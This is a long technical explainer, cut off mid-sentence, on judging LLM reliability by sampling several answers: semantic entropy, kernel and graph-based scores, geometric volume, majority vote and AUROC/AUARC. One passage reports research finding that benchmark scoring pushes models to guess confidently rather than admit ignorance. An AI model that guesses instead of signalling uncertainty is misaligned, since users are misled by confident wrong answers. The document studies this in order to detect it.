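# Sampling Several Responses to Judge Whether a Language Model Can Answer a Question

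## What can several answers to the same question tell us?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, usually picking each piece partly at random, so it can give different answers when asked the same question several times. Researchers treat these differences as a warning sign because a model whose answers vary widely is generally more likely to be wrong than one whose answers agree. A system that samples several answers before replying can decline to reply if they disagree too much. Otherwise, it can choose the answer most consistent with the others.

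Suppose a model answers the question "In what year did the bridge open?" ten times, giving 1931 six times, 1932 three times and 1937 once. Someone who saw only one of these answers, picked at random, would have a one-in-ten chance of seeing 1937 and couldn't tell that it was unusual. Someone who saw all ten would know that 1931 was the most common answer and that four of the ten answers were different, but couldn't be sure from them when the bridge opened.

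Leading models still guess often enough for this to matter. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, uses a test of factual recall to measure how often models give a wrong answer when they could have declined. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers. In October 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly and had a rate of 11%, so it was wrong on just under 5% of all questions.

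### From a probability distribution to ten answers

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, define a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, a token being a word or some other short run of characters. A question narrows that distribution to the responses that might follow it. For a question x and a response s with tokens s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the question and the tokens before it:

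p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) · p(s₂ | x, s₁) · … · p(sₙ | x, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The model computes the factors on the right one at a time. Given the question, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end of the response. One finished response is therefore one random draw from p(s | x). M is the number of responses to one question (papers also use m, n, N or K). If the software generates each response without showing the model the others, the M responses are independent draws.

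Temperature, or T, controls how random each draw is. The software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1, the probabilities stay as the model computed them. For simplicity, suppose that each year in the bridge example is a single token and that the model assigns 1931, 1932 and 1937 probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 0.5, these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02; at T = 2, they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and ten samples would all be 1931.

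Those ten copies would agree perfectly, but their agreement would be uninformative. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, warn that all their sampling methods give degenerate results at temperature 0. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs*, generate a default answer at low temperature and a separate batch at a temperature above 0 to measure the spread. They also include the temperature, T, in their symbol for the distribution they sample the batch from. A model's answers to the same question vary more at T = 2 than at T = 0.5, so a spread score is hard to interpret without its temperature.

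There are too many possible responses to compute the spread directly from p(s | x), and, as Lin and colleagues point out, many models are available only through services that return text without the probabilities. Sampling needs only the text. An answer with probability 0.6 will make up about 60% of a large sample. A sample of ten will usually include the common answers, but its estimate of that share has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and an answer with probability 0.05 has a 60% chance of not appearing at all.

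### Why invented answers tend to vary

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. OpenAI's summary of the paper, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that a widely used chatbot gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all wrong.

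Birthdays show why this happens. They follow no pattern, so a model that did not learn a person's birthday from its training text cannot work it out, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Nothing favours one date, so the model spreads its probability over many. If it spread the probability evenly, three samples would give three different dates more than 99% of the time. Real guesses are surely less even (1 January looks like a default), but they still vary far more than answers about a famous birthday, where one date gets nearly all the probability.

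It is still odd that the model named a date at all, given the instruction. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that signals its uncertainty correctly, and developers who optimise for such tests end up with models that guess.

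Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call errors of this sort confabulations, meaning claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. A claim is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the software's random draws. In their example, a model asked about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, sometimes names the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D, under identical instructions. In a blog post with the same title, their Oxford research group, OATML, describes testing for confabulations by asking again with a different seed and checking whether the answer changes.

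The less a model's wrong answers vary, the less likely the test is to catch them. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time. The correct answer is 1, so all ten answers were wrong, but they varied much less than the answers to the birthday question. A model can also give the same wrong answer in all ten samples, and then comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

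### Whether to answer, and which answer to give

The ten bridge answers can inform two decisions. The first is whether the system should reply or abstain, which means declining or passing the question to a person or another system. Because this decision concerns the question as a whole, it calls for *set-level uncertainty*, a single number that describes how much the M responses differ. If the system does reply, it also has to choose which response to return. This calls for *response-level confidence*, a number for each response that describes how well the other samples support it. A crude measure of this confidence is the number of other answers that match. Each 1931 matches five of the other nine answers, each 1932 matches two, and 1937 matches none. Designing a better measure involves deciding, among other things, whether 1931 and 1932 count as a near miss or as plain disagreement.

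Lin and colleagues write uncertainty as U(x), because it depends only on the question x, and confidence as C(x, s), because it also depends on the particular response s. They illustrate the difference with a model whose prediction of some quantity follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The variance σ² measures uncertainty and stays the same whichever value one picks as the prediction. The negative z-score −|y − μ|/σ can measure confidence in a particular prediction y, since it is 0 at the mean and falls as y moves away from it. With μ = 20 and σ = 3, a prediction of 20 scores 0 and a prediction of 26 scores −2, while the variance is 9 in both cases.

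The same illustration shows why a score that is good for choosing a response can be useless for deciding whether to reply. If σ rises from 3 to 30, the prediction at the mean still scores 0, the best possible score, even though the model's uncertainty about the answer is now very high. The simplest confidence measure that Lin and colleagues give for text, the probability of the response itself, p(s | x), doesn't have this defect, because it tends to fall as the distribution widens.

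U(x) has the opposite limitation. It gives one score to the whole bridge set, so it provides no reason to prefer 1931 to 1937. Lin and colleagues criticise earlier work for using U(x) to predict whether a particular response was correct, and in their experiments the confidence scores generally predicted this better. Phillips and colleagues make the same distinction between a "global" estimate for the batch and a "local" one for each response. Their local score measures uncertainty, so unlike C(x, s), it is high when a response is untypical of its batch.

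### Spread, accuracy and the chance of one right answer

It is easy to slide from "the answers disagree" to "the model is probably wrong" to "asking more often won't help". These are claims about three different quantities. The *spread* of the responses is what set-level uncertainty measures. *Single-draw accuracy*, p, is the probability that one sampled response is acceptable. *Pass@M* is the probability that at least one of M sampled responses is acceptable. All M independent draws fail with probability (1 − p)^M, so

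pass@M = 1 − (1 − p)^M

Suppose that the shares in the bridge example match the model's true probabilities exactly. Then p, and the value of pass@10 for a fresh batch of ten, depend on when the bridge really opened:

| Year the bridge opened | Spread of the answers | p | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.9999 |
| 1932 | 6, 3, 1 | 0.3 | 0.97 |
| 1937 | 6, 3, 1 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| Any other year | 6, 3, 1 | 0 | 0 |

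The spread is the same in every row. Someone who has only the ten answers can measure the spread but can't tell which row applies, so they can't calculate p or pass@10. The method is needed only when the right answer is unknown, and spread then has to be used in their place. Phillips and colleagues call their own measure a proxy for the risk of hallucination, not a guarantee that an answer is false.

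If a question has just one acceptable answer, p cannot be higher than the probability of the model's most common answer, so widely scattered answers limit how high p can be. In the bridge example, p is at most about 0.6, whichever year is right. But agreement doesn't guarantee that p is high, because the model could answer 1931 ten times either if p were close to 1 or if it had learned a wrong date and p were 0.

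Even the ceiling holds only if the question has one acceptable answer. Lin and colleagues mention the question of when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl, as of 2023. Both 2017 and 2018 are acceptable, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. A model that split its answers evenly between the two years would show considerable spread but still have a p of 1.

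A high pass@M means that a right answer is probably somewhere in the batch, not that the system will return it. If the bridge opened in 1937, a batch of ten contains the right year 65% of the time, but a system that picks the most common answer will usually reject it. The formula also applies to only one question at a time. If a model is always right on half of a set of questions and never right on the other half, its average p is 0.5. Putting 0.5 into the formula gives a pass@10 of 0.999, but the true average pass@10 is 0.5, because more sampling doesn't help on questions where p is 0.

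### Grading the scores

To test how well spread predicts errors, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. They mostly report two measures.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An uninformative uncertainty score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. For example, suppose a model answers five questions. Its three right answers have uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and its two wrong answers have scores of 0.4 and 0.9. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and the wrong answer has the higher score in five of them, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

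AUARC (the area under the accuracy-rejection curve) measures the benefit of using the score to reject answers. We reject answers one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and compute the accuracy of those that remain at each step. For the same five answers, accuracy starts at 3/5, rises to 3/4, falls to 2/3 when a right answer is rejected, then is 1 for the last two steps. The AUARC is the average of these five accuracies, 0.80. It would be 0.87 if the score had ranked both wrong answers as the most uncertain.

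Even a perfect ranking gives an AUARC below 1 here, because the curve starts at the model's accuracy before any rejection. AUARC therefore depends on both the quality of the score and the quality of the model, which makes a single figure hard to interpret on its own. For comparison, Lin and colleagues report the AUARC of random rejection, which equals the model's accuracy, and of an "oracle" that ranks perfectly. They drew 20 responses per question from LLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023, on the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA. Random rejection gave 0.61, the oracle 0.87 and their best spread score 0.85. Keeping only the less uncertain half of the questions raised accuracy from 62% to around 90%.

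Their oracle figures also quantify the difference between U(x) and C(x, s). On Natural Questions, a harder set, LLaMA's responses were right only 24% of the time. A perfect ranking of questions would have reached an AUARC of 0.48, compared with 0.58 for a perfect ranking of individual responses. Ranking responses does better because the 20 responses to one question often include both right and wrong answers, which a single score for the question cannot separate.

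AUROC and AUARC depend only on how a score ranks the answers, so doubling every score would change neither. A score can therefore do well on both without showing whether a value of 0.4 on a new question is high or low. Lin and colleagues concede that their confidence scores are "hardly interpretable" until someone calibrates them against answers already marked right or wrong.

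## How is the uncertainty of the whole set measured?

Most set-level scores are computed in three steps: sample M responses, compare their meanings, and summarise the comparisons in one number. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, write the last two steps as U = F(S). S is an M × M table whose entry in row i and column j is the similarity between responses i and j. F is the formula that turns this table into the score U. Researchers have worked mostly on F, although errors in S can distort the score at least as much.

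OATML drew ten responses per question at temperature 1, with two common restrictions on each token. Top-K sampling considers only the K most likely tokens (here 50). Nucleus sampling considers only the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total (here 0.9). Both remove unlikely continuations, so the responses tend to vary a little less than if they were drawn from the model's full distribution. The researchers also drew one response at temperature 0.1 and marked that one right or wrong.

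### Why the entropy of wordings misleads

The standard measure of how widely a probability distribution spreads is its Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. Entropy is 0 when one outcome has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, log k, when k outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For the bridge answers, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.898 nats. The maximum for three outcomes is 1.099.

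Each bridge answer was a bare year, so any two answers with the same meaning were also the same string. But models often answer in sentences, and then one meaning can be worded in many ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates the problem with the capital of France. If a model answers "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the model gives Paris a total probability of 0.9, but the entropy over strings is still 0.94 because the three probabilities have not changed. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers before calculating the entropy lowers it to 0.33.

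Longer responses also tend to have lower probabilities, because token probabilities multiply. Two tokens at 0.9 each give 0.81, and ten give 0.35. Long answers therefore raise the entropy even if there is little uncertainty about the facts. A common remedy, length normalisation, replaces the product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 in both cases. Kuhn and colleagues concede that this has little theoretical justification. It amounts to assuming that uncertainty doesn't depend on length, which may be false when the right answer is short and a long one is a sign of uncertainty.

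### Sorting responses by meaning

Kuhn and colleagues compute entropy over *meaning clusters*, which are groups of responses that say the same thing in different words. Two responses share a meaning if each implies the other (two-way entailment). "Paris is the capital of France" and "The capital of France is Paris" pass this test. "The bridge opened in May 1931" and "The bridge opened in 1931" fail because the first implies the second, but the second doesn't imply the first.

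To apply the test automatically, they use a natural language inference (NLI) model, which labels the relation between two texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Their model is a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeBERTa-large. They attach the question to each answer, since "Paris" on its own is not a claim, and run the model once in each direction. Measured against 300 generations they labelled by hand, the model's accuracy was 92.7% on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages. For sentence-length answers, OATML later switched to prompting GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model, with the question and both answers.

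The clustering algorithm takes the responses one at a time, starting a cluster with the first. It compares each later response with one member of each existing cluster in turn until a pair passes the test, then adds the response to that cluster. If no pair passes, the response starts a new cluster. If the bridge answers arrive as six 1931s, three 1932s and then 1937, the algorithm makes 12 comparisons, whereas checking every pair among the ten responses would take 45.

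This shortcut relies on matching being transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Sameness of meaning is transitive, but Lin and colleagues point out that an NLI model's judgments may not be. A looser test for matching can also break transitivity, so the score can depend on the order of the answers. For claims in biographies, OATML counted two answers as matching if at least one implied the other and neither contradicted the other. Under that rule, "the early 1930s" matches both 1931 and 1932, which don't match each other. If "the early 1930s" comes first, all three answers form one cluster and the entropy is 0. If 1931 comes first, they form two clusters and the entropy is 0.64.

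### Semantic entropy, with and without probabilities

The probability of a meaning c is the total probability of all the strings that express it:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over every string s in c

Semantic entropy is the Shannon entropy of this distribution over meanings:

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x), summed over every meaning c

Both sums run over far too many possibilities to compute, so researchers estimate them from a sample. Kuhn and colleagues add up the probabilities of the sampled strings in each cluster Cᵢ and average the negative logarithms over the |C| clusters:

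SE(x) ≈ −(1/|C|) Σ log p(Cᵢ | x)

They call this estimator unbiased, which means it is right on average. But the printed formula counts each sampled meaning once, no matter how often it came up. With the bridge probabilities, it gives (0.511 + 1.204 + 2.303)/3 = 1.34, well above the true 0.898. Averaging over the ten responses instead of the three clusters gives 0.898, because 1931 then counts six times. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) averages over responses.

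OATML takes a different route and rescales the cluster probabilities so that they add up to 1:

P(Cᵢ) = p(Cᵢ | x) / Σ p(Cⱼ | x), and SE(x) ≈ −Σ P(Cᵢ) log P(Cᵢ)

Without rescaling, length normalisation can produce probabilities that add up to more than 1. If two phrasings of the answer 1931 each had a geometric mean token probability of 0.9, that year would get a "probability" of 1.8. OATML reports in its blog post that the new estimator worked much better than the 2023 one.

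The definition of p(c | x) includes each distinct string once, even if it was sampled several times. Adding 0.6 for each of the six 1931s, 0.3 for each 1932 and 0.1 for 1937 would give weights of 3.6, 0.9 and 0.1, and an entropy of only 0.594. This would count the frequency of common answers twice, once through their probability and again through their number of copies.

For services that return only text, OATML's *discrete semantic entropy* replaces the probabilities with each cluster's share of the sample. If cluster i contains mᵢ of the M responses, then

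DSE(x) = −Σ (mᵢ/M) log(mᵢ/M)

For the bridge, the result is again 0.898. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) identifies this calculation as the plug-in estimator of entropy, which tends to be too low in small samples because it leaves out meanings that have not appeared.

Two-way entailment works poorly on whole paragraphs because two paragraphs may agree on some claims and differ on others, or cover different facts. For biographies written by GPT-4, OATML therefore used a language model to split each text into factual claims and write six questions that each claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times. The researchers computed discrete semantic entropy over those answers plus the original claim, and averaged it over the six questions. If every answer is "unknown", the entropy is 0, the same as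 for a perfectly certain model, so they set the uncertainty to its maximum whenever more than half the answers contained a refusal such as "unknown".

### Scores that allow for partial similarity

Discrete semantic entropy depends only on the sizes of the clusters. The bridge set would still score 0.898 if the minority answers were 1832 and "nobody ever built it". Discrete semantic entropy also gives the same score, 0, to every question on which all the samples fall into one cluster. *Semantic Energy* (2025) isolates such questions for the model Qwen3-8B, and semantic entropy's AUROC on them is exactly 0.5.

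An even simpler score is the number of meanings, which Lin and colleagues call NumSet. For the bridge it is 3. NumSet doesn't depend on how the responses divide among the meanings, so a split of 8, 1 and 1 scores the same as a split of 4, 3 and 3, although their entropies are 0.64 and 1.09.

Lin and colleagues also wanted a count that could take fractional values, since answers can be partly alike. To the question of which city had Zeus as its patron god, "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same answer nor completely different ones. They treat the responses as nodes in a network. The weight of the link between responses i and j, wᵢⱼ, is their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the two directions of comparison. If W is the matrix of these weights and D is a diagonal matrix holding the total of each row of W, the network's normalised Laplacian is

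L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

where I is the identity matrix. The number of eigenvalues of L that equal 0 is the number of disconnected pieces in the network. With all-or-nothing similarity, each piece is one meaning. With partial similarity, the network is usually all one piece, but groups with only weak links between them produce eigenvalues close to 0. The score gives these partial credit:

U_EigV = Σ max(0, 1 − λₖ)

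where λₖ is the k-th eigenvalue. The all-or-nothing bridge network has three eigenvalues of 0 and seven of 1, so U_EigV is 3. If 1931 and 1932 had a similarity of 0.5, it would be 2.3. McCabe and colleagues object that the score can fall below the number of meanings already observed, as it does here. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a question about which rock group Dave Gilmore and Roger Waters belonged to scored slightly above 2. A question about what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier drew more varied answers and scored almost 6.

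Their other main score, U_Deg, is the average distance between two responses, where distance is 1 minus similarity:

U_Deg = trace(M·I − D)/M²

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. In the bridge set, each 1931 answer has a row total of 6, each 1932 answer has 3 and the 1937 answer has 1, so the trace of D is 36 + 9 + 1 = 46 and U_Deg is (100 − 46)/100 = 0.54. This means that two answers picked at random, with replacement, would give different years 54% of the time. The average includes each response's distance of 0 from itself, so ten completely different answers would score 0.9 rather than 1.

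U_EigV and U_Deg are closely related. When every response has a similarity of 1 with itself and no eigenvalue exceeds 1, U_EigV is the sum of 1/Dᵢᵢ over the responses. For example, six responses at 1/6, three at 1/3 and one at 1 add up to 3. In that case, both scores depend only on the row totals, which may help explain why Lin and colleagues found that they performed similarly.

Row totals can hide how the answers are grouped. If ten answers form two opposing groups of five, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between them, U_Deg is 0.5 and U_EigV is 2. Ten vague answers with a similarity of 4/9 between every pair get the same scores, although they don't form separate groups.

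*Kernel language entropy*, which Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, introduced, does distinguish these two batches. It starts from a similarity matrix K, called a kernel, that has no negative eigenvalues and whose diagonal adds up to 1. The eigenvalues of K then also add up to 1 and can stand in for probabilities:

KLE(x) = −Σ λₖ log λₖ

This is the von Neumann entropy, which physicists use for mixtures of quantum states. The simplest kernel for ten responses is the similarity table divided by 10. With it, the two camps score 0.69 and the vague answers 1.79. The all-or-nothing bridge table has eigenvalues of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 (the rest are 0), so its kernel language entropy is 0.898, the same as its semantic entropy. Nikitin and colleagues prove that, for any clustering, some kernel reproduces semantic entropy exactly. If 1931 and 1932 instead have a similarity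 of 0.5 in the bridge table, its kernel language entropy falls to 0.789.

The researchers build the kernel from a network of NLI verdicts, in which entailment counts 1, neutral 0.5 and contradiction 0 in each direction. Their preferred version is the heat kernel, e^(−tL), where L is the unnormalised Laplacian D − W. It spreads similarity along the links like heat, and t sets how far. At t = 0, each response resembles only itself, so any ten responses have an entropy of log 10, or 2.303. At very large t, the entropy of any connected network approaches 0. The method therefore needs a sensible t, which the researchers choose either from labelled questions or by checking how quickly the entropy falls in artificial networks.

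Nikitin and colleagues argue that uncertainty should be lower when a model's different answers are close in meaning. Whether that is right depends on the question. Someone who wants to know roughly how old a bridge is may not care whether it opened in 1931 or 1932. KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D are also very similar answers, but someone asking which mutation a cancer drug targets needs to know which of the two it is.

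Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *SeSE* that pairwise similarity also leaves out nesting. In their example, two batches each contain three groups of answers, but in one batch two of the groups are variants of a broader answer, "greening". They think that batch should count as less uncertain. Their method searches for the tree of responses that describes the network most compactly and uses that tree's entropy as the score. With a single-layer tree, the method can reproduce semantic entropy.

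### Measuring volume instead

Phillips and colleagues measure uncertainty using the positions of the responses rather than pairwise comparisons. A sentence encoder turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space where texts with similar meanings should lie close together. They then reduce the number of dimensions and measure how much room the responses take up.

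To find the outline of the cloud of points, they use archetypal analysis. It looks for K points, called archetypes, that satisfy two conditions. Each archetype must be a weighted average of the responses' embeddings, and weighted averages of the archetypes must reproduce the embeddings as closely as possible. All weights are at least 0 and add up to 1 in each average. If the rows of X are the embeddings, the method chooses weight matrices A and B to minimise

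‖X − ABX‖²

and the archetypes are the rows of BX. The algorithm improves A and B in turn until they settle. An average of the archetypes can't lie outside the shape that they span, so good archetypes tend to sit near the edge of the cloud. (A typical clustering method would look for the centres of dense groups instead.)

The convex hull of the archetypes is the smallest convex shape that contains them: a triangle for three, a tetrahedron for four. *Geometric Volume* is the logarithm of its volume, divided by its number of dimensions d:

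H_G = (1/d) log(Vol + ε)

The constant ε, for example 10⁻¹², avoids taking the logarithm of 0.

A theorem about continuous distributions links volume to entropy. If a random point always falls inside a region of volume V, its entropy is at most log V, and equals log V only if the point's distribution is uniform, meaning it is equally likely to be anywhere in the region. This follows from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is never negative. The divergence of the point's distribution from the uniform one equals log V minus the point's entropy, so the entropy can't exceed log V.

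The theorem applies only if the region contains everything the model might say, which statisticians call the support of the distribution. Since every archetype is an average of sampled points, the hull can't extend beyond the sample, and it may miss a response that the model gives one time in fifty. Suppose embeddings had one dimension and the true distribution were uniform between 0 and 10, with an entropy of log 10, or 2.30. If ten samples ranged from 1 to 9, the hull's length would be at most 8, so the supposed upper bound on the entropy would be at most log 8, or 2.08, which is too low. Even sampled responses can fall outside the hull, because Phillips and colleagues prove only that it contains the reconstructed points. They acknowledge that the bound holds only insofar as the hull approximates the true support.

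Short answers raise a further difficulty because the theorem requires probability to be spread continuously over the region, and three repeated years occupy only three points. We can still measure the triangle they form. If the encoder places the three years one unit apart, with one archetype on each, the triangle's area is 0.433 and H_G is −0.42. If 1931 and 1932 are only 0.1 apart and both remain one unit from 1937, H_G falls to −1.50. The score therefore depends on the distances between answers, which semantic entropy leaves out. It doesn't depend on how often each answer appears, so splits of 6, 3 and 1 or 4, 3 and 3 would give the same triangle, and one unusual response in ten can enlarge the hull considerably.

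Phillips and colleagues compare their score with two alternatives. Some earlier methods draw a separate hull around each cluster and add up the areas, so two tight clusters score close to 0 no matter how far apart they are. Another method, Semantic Volume, measures the volume of a parallelepiped, a slanted box in many dimensions. Phillips and colleagues show that the box built on the edges of their hull has (K − 1)! times the hull's volume, so the hull gives a tighter bound. But if every question has the same number of archetypes, this factor is the same for all of them and doesn't change their ranking.

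### What happens when the comparison is wrong

Every score based on comparing pairs of responses inherits the mistakes of the comparison. A *false split* puts responses with the same meaning into different clusters, which raises the score, and a *false merge* puts responses with different meanings into the same cluster, which lowers it. The table shows both for the bridge set. In the false split, four of the answers that say 1931 give only the year and two also mention the month, so strict two-way entailment separates them.

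| Score | Three separate meanings | 1931 and 1932 half similar | 1931 split into 4 and 2 | 1931 and 1932 merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.898 | 0.898 | 1.280 | 0.325 |
| Number of meanings | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| U_EigV | 3 | 2.3 | 4 | 2 |
| U_Deg | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.898 | 0.789 | 1.280 | 0.325 |

Splitting a cluster raises semantic entropy by the cluster's share of the sample multiplied by the entropy of the split, which here is 0.6 × 0.637 = 0.382. Splitting the most common answer therefore tends to raise it the most, which penalises consistent models. If all ten responses meant the same thing and the comparison divided them five and five, the entropy would rise from 0 to 0.693, not far below the score for the genuine disagreement about the bridge.

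OATML reports that a model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The clustering separated the year from the full date, so the method wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. *SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) describes six answers to the question of which planet is third from the sun. Three amount to Earth, two to Saturn and one to Mars, but two-way NLI produced five clusters instead of three. For example, it separated "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" from "The answer is Saturn" because the first implies the second but the second doesn't imply the first. The two extra clusters raise discrete semantic entropy from 1.01 to 1.56.

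False merges, which group different answers as one, are harder to notice because they make a batch look safer. OATML found that its system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to the question of what encephalitis inflames, though they differ in this context. The group strongly recommends checking real examples before relying on the clusters.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which clustering by a language model was about 94% accurate on short factual questions, and most of the errors were false splits of wordy refusals. Kuhn and colleagues report similar figures for their NLI model. Hoche and colleagues found much worse results, but they chose pairs that would expose weaknesses. For correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a much longer sentence, NLI models gave an average similarity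 of just 0.29. Both results can hold because a classifier can do well on typical pairs and still fail on a particular kind, which a model that gives wordy answers may produce constantly.

Embeddings have the opposite weakness, since they can rate two responses as similar when the key fact differs. SINdex and *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) cluster responses by their embeddings, which avoids running an NLI model on every pair. But when Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in correct answers, a general-purpose encoder still gave the original and changed versions an average similarity of 0.91. Counting shared words, which Lin and colleagues tried, also takes little compute but has the same flaw. "The bridge opened in 1931" and "The bridge opened in 1932" share four of six distinct words, for a similarity of 0.67, while "1931" and "The bridge opened in 1931" score only 0.2 even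 though they give the same answer.

When an NLI model compares the answers, the measured uncertainty depends on which of the model's outputs one uses. Lin and colleagues asked a language model why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, and its ten answers included "There's no cure" and "a large flock of birds". Few of the answers contradicted one another, so a similarity based on the absence of contradiction gave fairly low uncertainty, while one based on entailment gave high uncertainty. Across their experiments, the choice of similarity mattered more than the choice among their formulas for summarising it.

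Hoche and colleagues reached the same conclusion by changing how answers are compared while keeping the formulas the same. They trained an encoder to place correct answers to a question close together and far from incorrect ones. The average AUROC over 18 combinations of model and dataset rose from 0.610 to 0.726 for semantic entropy, and from 0.677 to 0.756 for kernel language entropy with the heat kernel. Part of the gain may reflect a weak starting point, since OATML reported an average of 0.790 for semantic entropy on other models and questions. The training also treats all correct answers to a question as having the same meaning, which is wrong for questions like the one about the Eagles' Super Bowl win.

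Someone who knows how often the judge errs can correct for it, at least in simple cases. Among the 45 pairs of bridge answers, 18 match. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of matching pairs and wrongly matches 10% of the others. On average it will report 16.2 + 2.7 = 18.9 matches, or 42% of pairs, and (0.42 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) recovers the true 40%. This works because the error rates are the same for every pair. Real judges are surely more likely to confuse 1931 with 1932 than with 1832. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) analyses false matches that vary in this way, and *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) analyses judges that recognise some meanings more reliably than others. In both cases, the uneven error rates change how fast the best possible estimate of semantic entropy improves with more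 samples, even when every error rate is known exactly.

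## How is the best response in the set chosen?

A set-level score is the same for every response in the set, so it cannot distinguish right responses from wrong ones within a question, and its AUROC there is exactly 0.5. In *Semantic Density*, Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024) criticize semantic entropy for this reason, and also because it treats any two responses as either equivalent or not, without measuring how similar they are.

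The usual response-level scores favour responses that resemble the others, and they differ mainly in what they count as resemblance.

### Majority vote

The simplest method returns the most common answer. If yᵢ is the answer in response i, the vote chooses the y that maximises

Σ 1[yᵢ = y], summed over the M responses

where 1[yᵢ = y] is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. For the bridge, 1931 wins with six votes.

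*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) applied this vote to reasoning problems, where each response contains a chain of thought (worked steps that lead to a final answer). The method, called self-consistency, counts only the final answers, so two responses that reach 18 by different steps agree. With 40 samples per problem, voting improved arithmetic accuracy over a single chain of thought for all four models tested. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the accuracy of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

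The right answer wins the vote if it gets more votes than any other answer, even if it gets less than half of the total. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability 0.3, and the remaining 0.7 is spread evenly over seven wrong answers. In forty samples, the right answer gets 12 votes on average and each wrong answer gets 4. If the 0.7 is instead split evenly between two wrong answers, each gets 14 votes on average, and one of them will usually win. Single-draw accuracy is 0.3 in both cases, so it alone isn't enough to predict whether voting will help.

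*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes the vote as a Monte Carlo estimate of the distribution of answers, meaning an estimate made from random draws. Because this is the model's own distribution, a vote tends to find the answer the model gives most often, which may be wrong however many samples one draws.

Voting on sentences requires grouping them into meaning clusters, and clustering mistakes affect the vote counts. In the false split from the bridge example, two of the six 1931 responses also mention the month and are placed in a separate cluster. The bare 1931 still wins with four votes, but the two more detailed responses get only two votes each. They rank below 1932, which has three, even though they give the same year as the winner.

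### Average similarity to the other samples

Lin and colleagues replace the count of exact matches with an average similarity. In their network of responses, Dⱼⱼ is the total similarity between response j and all M responses, including itself. Dividing by M gives

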